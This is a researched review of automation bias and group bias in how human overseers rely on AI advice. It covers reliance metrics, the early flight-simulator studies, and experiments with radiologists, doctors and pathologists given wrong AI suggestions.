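# Automation bias and group bias in how people rely on AI outputs

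## What the biases are and how reliance on AI is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of other available evidence, even when the output is wrong. It becomes a practical concern wherever an organisation uses an AI system to advise a person who makes the decision. The system produces a score, label or recommendation, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a shortlist of job applicants. The person, called the overseer, can accept, change or reject that output.

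Much of the case for using AI in lending, hiring and health care depends on human oversight. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers often present the overseer as a last defence against the system's failures, which assumes that people can correct those failures. Two biases could undermine that assumption. Overseers may defer to the AI too readily, and they may treat its advice differently depending on the social group of the person it concerns.

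### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared.

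Under an older definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people go wrong because they stop checking. They use the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024). This is probably only part of the explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect that researchers have described as looking but not seeing.

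Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, treats the two as paired problems for military use of AI. It puts more emphasis on automation bias, on the grounds that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns. The same overseer can accept some bad advice and refuse some good advice in the same day, so a measure of reliance has to count both errors.

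### The group biases

Three further biases concern how people think about groups. In-group favouritism is a preference for members of one's own group. Group attribution bias is generalising from one person to their whole group. Psychologists also use the term for inferring the views of a group's members from a decision the group made. Out-group homogeneity is seeing members of another group as more alike than members of one's own. Early experiments examined this effect by asking students about a rival university.

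Google's machine-learning glossary lists all of these, along with automation bias, as human biases that can affect how people collect and interpret data, how they design a system and how users interact with it. In the hiring examples on Google's course page for developers, two engineers training a résumé-screening model believe that graduates of their own computer-science academy are better qualified, or that everyone who did not attend such an academy lacks the expertise. Recruiters could hold the same beliefs when they decide which of the finished model's recommendations to accept.

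Listing the biases together does not show that they interact. A narrower idea, selective adherence, connects them. It means following advice more often when it agrees with a stereotype or preference about the group of the person being judged. Researchers have looked for it among Dutch citizens and civil servants, for example. Out-group homogeneity could plausibly have a similar effect, because an overseer who sees the members of another group as much alike has less individual detail to weigh against the AI's label. Few studies have tested this directly in an oversight task.

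All of these are biases of the overseer, separate from any skew in the system. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of bias in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Forty-six people used a tool that helped them distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. One version of the tool was biased because the researchers had trained it on data with too many dengue cases. The participants' own bias was base rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common each disease is. The researchers found that the two biases reinforced each other.

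### Four outcomes

To learn whether advice changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. Researchers usually ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found this design in 20 of them.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed the most common scheme for scoring such experiments. They keep only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice disagree. In a yes-or-no task, one of the two must be right, and the person can choose either as the final answer, which gives four outcomes.

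| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person stays with the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | Rightly switching | Wrongly staying (under-reliance) |
| Person right, AI wrong | Wrongly switching (over-reliance) | Rightly staying |

Cases where the person initially agreed with the AI are excluded because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already held the same view. Wrongly switching corresponds closely to a measure of automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI. That measure, taken from an earlier review, is the rate at which wrong system output overturns an initially correct judgement.

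Two shares follow from the table.

Relative AI reliance = rightly switching ÷ (rightly switching + wrongly staying)

Relative self-reliance = rightly staying ÷ (rightly staying + wrongly switching)

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer, as a share of the cases in which they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer, as a share of the cases in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong, so a person who always did this would score 1 on both measures.

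Neither share means much on its own. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores 0 and 1. Someone who switches in 30% of disagreements without knowing which advice is good will score about 0.3 and 0.7. The two shares add up to about 1 for anyone who switches regardless of whether the advice is right, so only a sum clearly above 1 indicates that the person can tell right advice from wrong.

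This check changes how one reads the experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran with their measure. About 200 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate on the full task, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. They therefore switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, and mostly kept their original answers. This makes the high self-reliance weaker evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice than Schemmer and colleagues take it to be. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their AI reliance was higher, at 38.87%, while their self-reliance was nearly the same, at 69.45%. This is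 better evidence of some discernment, though the difference in AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

Other forms of explanation have pushed the two shares in opposite directions. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations based on features alone. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but an experimenter who recorded only how often people took good advice would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in self-reliance.

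### Weight of advice

Switching and staying make sense when the answer is a category. When it is a number, researchers measure how far the person moved toward the advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose an insurance assessor first estimates a repair at €4,000, an AI estimates €6,000, and the assessor settles on €5,500. The assessor has moved €1,500 of the €2,000 towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the assessor ignored the AI, 0.5 means they moved halfway, and 1 means they adopted the AI's number. If the assessor reacts against the advice and drops to €3,500, the value is −0.25. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute values, so its version would give 0.25 in that last case and not show the direction of the movement. The measure is undefined when the advice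 equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

Weight of advice does not show who was right. If the repair turns out to cost €4,500, the assessor who moved to €5,500 doubled their error from €500 to €1,000. If it turns out to cost €6,000, the same change cut their error by three quarters, from €2,000 to €500.

### A worked example

In a simple example, an overseer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions alone, then makes them again after seeing an AI's advice. When the advice matches the overseer's first answer, the overseer keeps that answer.

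| Who is right at first | Cases | Overseer switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | – | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the overseer | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 79 |

The overseer alone would have been right in 60 + 10 = 70 cases, and the AI is right in 60 + 20 = 80. The overseer's relative AI reliance is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, and their relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. The overseer's final decisions are right in 60 + 16 + 3 = 79 cases.

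With the AI's advice, the overseer made 79 correct decisions, up from 70 alone, gaining 16 cases by switching and losing 7. That is one fewer than the AI would have made alone, because the overseer caught 3 of its 20 errors but rejected its correct advice in 4 other cases. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term complementarity only when the final decisions are better than the AI's alone, so this overseer just misses it. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone, so 79 fails that test too. With perfect judgement about when to switch, the same overseer and AI would have reached 90.

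Suppose that 5 of the 10 cases in which only the overseer was right concern members of the overseer's own group, and the other 5 concern members of another group. The overseer wrongly switches in 2 of the 5 in-group cases and in all 5 out-group cases. Relative self-reliance is then 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 for the in-group and 0 for the out-group, while the overall figure is still 0.3. Someone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the overseer gives way to wrong advice fairly often, but would not know that the overseer kept a correct judgement only in in-group cases.

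A gap like this is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove group bias. Ten cases are very few. If 7 wrong switches fell at random across two sets of 5, a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would appear about one time in six. The out-group cases might also have been harder, or the AI's wrong advice on them more convincing. Experimenters deal with this by showing the same file with a different name or photograph, so that only the apparent group changes. They also need to separate favourable from unfavourable advice. An overseer who favours the in-group is likely to resist a wrong recommendation to reject one of its members but may willingly follow a wrong recommendation to accept one, so an average over both kinds of advice could show no gap.

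### Why a high acceptance rate does not show bias

The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, which is how often the overseer's final decision matches the AI's output. A high rate does not necessarily mean that the overseer is rubber-stamping. In the worked example the rate is 93%, but in 70 of those 93 matches the overseer agreed with the AI before seeing its advice, and in 16 the advice corrected the overseer's mistake. The advice did harm in only 7. The ideal overseer, who reached 90 correct decisions, would have matched the AI in 90 cases, so the acceptance rates of a perfect judge of advice and a rather poor one differ by only three percentage points.

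Campagner and colleagues make the same objection using data from four medical studies, covering 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied a good deal between settings. They conclude that agreement and switching rates are insufficient measures. Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion, though 8 of the 22 experiments in their review report agreement rates and 8 report switching rates.

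A high acceptance rate can be the sensible policy. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a person cannot recognise any pattern in an AI's errors, the best course is to follow the AI always when it is better on average than the person and never when it is worse. In the worked example, an overseer who could not tell good advice from bad would do best to accept everything. That would give 80 correct decisions, one more than the overseer actually achieved, with a relative self-reliance of 0. Low self-reliance therefore counts as automation bias only if the overseer had other evidence that should have changed the decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this distinction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task. It measures separately how much people lose by following the AI too much or too little and how much they lose because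 they cannot tell when to follow it.

When most advice is right, people can also score higher on appropriate reliance by accepting more of it, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the rate of appropriate reliance was 2.1 percentage points higher in one comparison, and 3.8 points higher in another, when the advice came with a plain-language explanation. But the study detected no difference between the explanations' effect on acceptance of right advice and their effect on acceptance of wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people had learned to tell the two apart.

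### What a test needs

A test of automation bias must therefore include wrong advice, because a careful overseer and a credulous one give the same answer when the AI is right. Wrong advice may be rare in ordinary use, so experimenters plant it. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, made half the advice wrong. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time may therefore make participants more watchful and understate automation bias with a system that rarely fails.

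Measuring the effect of wrong advice also requires a comparison with no advice, because people make mistakes without help. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated computer system. Every case contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Depending on the case, the system gave correct alerts, gave no alerts, or missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to check alerts against it.

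| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The system accounts for only 28.7 points of the 77.8% omission error rate with wrong alerts, because students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs unaided. They rarely made commission errors unaided, so false alarms account for nearly all of those. Lyell and colleagues also found large benefits from correct alerts in the same experiment, so a finding of automation bias is not by itself a reason to switch an aid off.

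The decide-first design compares each final answer with the person's own first answer to the same case. In the worked example, the overseer ended up agreeing with 17 of the AI's 20 wrong outputs. An older scoring method described by Raees and Papangelis would count all 17 as over-reliance, even though the overseer had already reached the same wrong answer alone in 10 of them. Schoeffer and colleagues raise two objections to the design. In much real work, people never form an independent judgement before they see the AI's output, and having to state one may anchor them to it, so that they resist advice they would otherwise have taken. Decide-first experiments may therefore underestimate deference in offices where people see the AI's score as soon as they open a file.

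Reliance on AI advice can also be compared with reliance on the same advice from a human. Google's course page defines automation bias as favouring automated results over non-automated ones "irrespective of the error rates of each", and its example is a team eager to deploy a defect detector whose precision and recall were both 15% lower than those of human inspectors. Under that definition, showing that people follow wrong advice from a machine doesn't establish automation bias, since they might follow wrong advice from a colleague just as often. A comparison with no advice measures the harm that wrong advice does, while a comparison with human advice measures whether the harm is greater when the advice comes from a machine. Wrong advice could do a great deal of harm even if overseers had no preference for machines, and the harm to the people affected by their decisions would be the same.

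## Flight-simulator experiments that first showed automation bias

The best-known early experiment on automation bias came out of aviation research and compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same task without one. By the 1990s, computers on airliners calculated routes, navigated and monitored the engines for faults. The industry had adopted them largely to reduce human error.

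An engine-fire simulation in 1992 suggested that automated aids could introduce new errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe how an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Kathleen Mosier, who led the study, worked on the problem through the 1990s with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and they named it automation bias.

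### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each sat alone at a screen with four panels. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. The second showed a map of the aircraft passing a series of waypoints, and the student had to press a button at each. The third had gauges that occasionally moved into a red zone and stayed there for ten seconds unless the student pressed the right button. The fourth was for an automated aid, which announced events and recommended a response. Only half of the students had the aid.

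The eight flights included 100 events, and the aid handled 88 correctly. It failed to announce six, which gave students the chance to make omission errors. For another six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, which gave them the chance to make commission errors. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

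| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The omission result is clearer than the commission result because both groups faced the same six events. Students without the aid almost never missed them, so the events were easy to notice for someone who was watching. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did not respond at all. Commission errors have no direct comparison because students without the aid had no directives to follow, but they were very common among students with it. Only one of those students made none, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong directives.

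The totals in Skitka's report show that the aid still improved the overall score. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it, and on the other 12 events they gave about 6 fewer. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

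### Pilots and the false fire warning

Students taking part for course credit may not have cared much about the task. In *Automation Bias*, a companion study from 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press report on the research, the pilots flew simulated routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the crew alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire.

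Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alerting message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected in such an event but had not been there. A pilot could therefore sincerely report having confirmed a warning that nothing in the cockpit supported. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on overseers' written reasons to show that they checked an AI's output, because an honest account can include evidence that the overseer never saw.

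Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones.

### Accountability and a second crew member

Mosier and colleagues also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This pattern comes from an analysis done after the experiment, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

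Skitka found that adding a second crew member had no significant effect on omission or commission errors. In this experiment, 144 students did a shorter version of the flight task, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot, and both had to watch for events. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. A parallel NASA study found that the bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

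The result is only limited evidence against using a second checker. The co-pilots were not free to watch the instruments because they also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. They also saw the aid's output at the same moment as the pilot. The experiment shows that adding a busy colleague at the same screen may achieve little, but it does not test two people who examine a case separately. This limit matters for rules such as the EU AI Act's requirement that two people verify certain biometric identifications.

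The same experiment compared several kinds of instruction. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they *must*. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the stricter instruction nor the reminder reduced errors significantly. A third set of students, who were also instructed to verify, learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. They made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but no fewer omission errors. This is probably because a directive prompts a trained person to check it, but there is no such prompt when the aid fails to give a directive.

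### Why people follow the aid

The simplest explanation is that people stop checking to save effort. Skitka told Aviation Today, "People like to take short cuts." The 1999 experiment does not clearly support this explanation. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as the other students did, reported as much effort, and tracked the target no better, so any effort they saved on the gauges did not clearly go into another part of the task. However, the ratings are weak evidence because each student had experienced only one version of the task.

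Another explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant. But Skitka's students underestimated their aid, which announced 94% of events, when they put the figure at about 81% on average. They also knew the gauges were always right, so when they obeyed a wrong directive, they followed the source they rated as less reliable.

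Skitka then tested whether people prefer a computer's information even when they can see other evidence that contradicts it. In three studies with 200 students in total, she described an emergency in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant in which the computer indicated one thing and the gauges another. She checked that the students had understood both, told them how reliable each source was, and asked what they would do. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. The students showed no general preference for the computer and tended to choose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other evidence, not because they see it and discount it.

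These studies also found that students in the car and the nuclear plant tended to side with whichever source called for action, especially when acting was safe or failing to act could be disastrous. This preference complicates the flight results, because the wrong directives in the simulator called for action, while the gauges generally implied that students should do nothing or something else. The false fire warning also called for action. Some apparent obedience to a machine may therefore be reluctance to do nothing in a possible emergency.

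People may also hand over responsibility to the computer. Skitka drew on research into social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one experiment she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If a computer counts as a member of the team, its user may relax in the same way. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

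Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a more general account in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. In their account, a person who trusts an aid more than its performance warrants gives less attention to the raw data it summarises and more to other tasks. Because a reliable aid seldom fails, little happens to correct this habit. When the aid does fail, the person may not look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

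This account fits the aviation evidence best. It explains omission and commission errors by the same mechanism, without requiring people to believe that the computer is infallible. It could also help explain the pilots' false memories, since someone who barely registers an instrument may later recall the reading they expected. Skitka's scenario studies do not count against it, because she made sure that every student had taken in the contrary reading. However, the account lacks direct evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman himself noted that few studies could show whether people who make commission errors give the contrary information too little weight or fail to process it.

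### Whether reliance on a good aid is a bias

Relying on an aid that is usually right can be reasonable even for someone who could catch its errors by checking. Suppose that its advice is wrong with probability *p*, that acting on wrong advice costs *L*, and that a check costs *c* and always catches the mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if

*p* × *L* > *c*

If the advice is wrong 6% of the time, checking it is worthwhile only when a mistake would be at least about 17 times as bad as the effort of checking. Someone who skips the check when a mistake would be less serious than that will sometimes be wrong, but has not made a bad decision.

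The student experiment gives this argument some support. A student who obeyed the aid without looking at the gauges would have been right on 88 of the 100 events, while students without the aid averaged 83.68. The way students actually used the aid also improved their results at that level of reliability. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the aid would have stopped helping only once it failed on about one event in five.

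But students could have used the aid's prompts and still watched the gauges, which seems to have interfered little with tracking the target. Those without the aid noticed 97% of the six test events and tracked the target about as well as everyone else. The argument is even weaker for the pilots. Shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake, other indicators were available, and the pilots said that the warning alone did not justify a shutdown.

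Jovchevski and colleagues try to separate reasonable reliance from bias by asking what evidence was accessible. They count contrary evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise expected in the role could recognise it with due mental effort. This excludes information in the system that takes unreasonable effort to find. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli military. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made without time for verification are a misuse of the system rather than automation bias, which places the fault with whoever set the pace of work.

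Where the evidence was accessible, the paper distinguishes two kinds of automation bias:

- **Weak automation bias** is following the aid without consulting the contrary evidence.
- **Strong automation bias** is following the aid after attending to the contrary evidence.

The distinction matters for blame. The paper treats weak automation bias in high-stakes work as negligence, because the person had a duty to check. Someone with strong automation bias has checked, but gives the machine's judgement more weight than the evidence or their own assessment. Skitka's students seem mostly to fit the weak form, if she is right that they failed to check. The paper's main example of the strong form is pathologists who abandon a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from an AI.

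One objection is that those pathologists may simply have been unsure of themselves, which would make it rational to defer to a system with a good record. The only true cases of strong automation bias would then be people who were confident that the machine was wrong and followed it anyway, and such people may hardly exist. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the person is. In practice, they judge this by whether the resulting decisions were correct, which is not enough on its own because someone who sensibly relies on a good aid will also make some wrong decisions.

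Their example of a loan officer is more persuasive. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but he is not confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few gig workers, but he defers because the system has generally been accurate. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The example also shows how automation bias can harm one group more than others even if the overseer has no prejudice against it, because the officer trusts the system equally for all applicants when it is least reliable for applicants like this one.

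A 2024 trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, and described by Jovchevski and colleagues, provides experimental evidence for the strong form. Participants studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label therefore led more of them to act against a judgement they had already formed. It is less certain that they were wrong to do so, because a player's past choices, unlike a gauge that is always accurate, are an uncertain guide to the next one, and participants could reasonably have supposed that the AI had information they lacked.

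The pilots do not fit neatly into either category. If they never looked at the other indicators, their bias was weak. If they looked and saw what they expected to see, they consulted the evidence without knowingly overruling it. In that case, accusing them of negligence would be partly unfair, and telling them to look again might not help.

Skitka found her results encouraging for designers. If people use contrary evidence once they notice it, better displays and training could reduce errors by drawing their attention to it. This approach depends on strong automation bias being rare, because a more prominent gauge will not change the mind of someone who has already read it and still follows the machine.

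## Doctors and annotators given wrong AI suggestions

The students in Skitka's flight simulator could catch the aid's mistakes by looking at gauges that were always accurate. Doctors rarely have anything so reliable to check against. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a mammogram can look at the image again, but must then decide whether to trust their own reading.

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the experiment as one of nine central studies.

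| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer for 70% of the 40 mammograms. If the radiologists' rates held across all 40, the very experienced ones would have done barely better than that, at about 71%. The inexperienced ones would have got only about 62% right, so they were following bad advice while also rejecting some good advice.

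How much harm a real system would do depends on how often it is wrong. A wrong suggestion lowered inexperienced readers' accuracy by 60 points, so at the experiment's error rate of 30%, their overall accuracy would be 18 points lower than with an aid that never failed. At an error rate of 3%, it would be only 1.8 points lower if each wrong suggestion had the same effect. But each one might do more damage, because people tend to watch a reliable aid less closely.

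The simulated AI also limits how far the result applies. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, such as those unlike its training data, and its errors may be more or less convincing than errors that researchers assign. If it fails mainly on images that radiologists also find difficult, they will make fewer correct readings that its errors could change.

AI support can still bring a large benefit in practice despite findings like this. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44%.

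### Separating bad advice from ordinary mistakes

The mammography figures compare radiologists' performance with right and wrong AI suggestions, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have done alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much of the error remains without the advice.

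Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw these suggestions in only some of the consultations. The researchers could therefore check how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

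When the AI was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time. When the suggestions were hidden, they still agreed 38.8% of the time. Roughly two thirds of the agreement could therefore be shared error rather than deference. This is plausible because the AI worked from the doctor's own conversation with the patient, so a question the doctor failed to ask could lead both to the same mistake. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and with so few doctors the study could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated a small one.

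The assistant helped overall. Doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. But the comparison favored the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not consult any reference material. At least one of the researchers also lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

A larger study gives firmer evidence that wrong AI advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2020s paper on medical education, reports that 223 health professionals doing a simulated diagnostic task were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than without advice. Right advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure is presumably a ratio of odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

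Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably prevent this harm. Sánchez includes a randomised trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes what is probably the same trial and reports significant automation bias. This result is evidence against the idea that doctors go wrong only because they do not know AI makes mistakes. It does not show that the training was useless, which would require a comparison with untrained physicians given the same advice. Sánchez is cautious about the evidence of harm in general because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

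Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another randomised trial in Sánchez's review, physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good answers or asked questions that did not produce them. A hospital could therefore have an accurate system that changes few decisions, which is the opposite of the problem in the mammography experiment.

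### Residents reading written cases

Less experienced doctors seem more likely to follow wrong advice. The clearest recent example is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

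The residents read 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. The researchers made a right and a wrong version of the advice for every case and randomly gave each resident one or the other. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then classified each case and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine annual screening.

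| Correct recommendations | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the advanced residents, but the early-stage residents made about 41% fewer correct recommendations overall and about half as many in malignant cases, where following a reassuring estimate could delay a cancer diagnosis. The early-stage residents also had more confidence in the AI when its estimate was wrong, with a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for the advanced residents.

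This comparison is cleaner than one between different images, because the same cases appeared with right and wrong advice. But the residents never answered without advice, so the study could not show whether they gave up a correct answer for the AI's or had no answer of their own. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the drop, since even with right advice, early-stage residents put only 44% of malignant cases in the correct diagnostic category. Following the AI may be the best choice for someone who cannot interpret the findings, and the failure lies partly in asking that person to supervise it.

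The cases were also written descriptions that already stated the important findings, so an advanced resident only had to know what those findings implied. On a real mammogram, the resident would first have to see the findings, and the AI's suggestion might affect where they looked. The fact that wrong suggestions barely affected advanced residents in this experiment therefore does not conflict with the large errors that very experienced radiologists made in the 2023 study.

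### Pathologists who gave an answer first

*Stuck on Suggestions* comes closer to measuring overturned judgements. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Doctors need this estimate because a genetic test is only reliable if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. The experts assessed every image first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI model. Around half of the predictions were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors, so the researchers did not need to make up wrong ones.

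With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed this line to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

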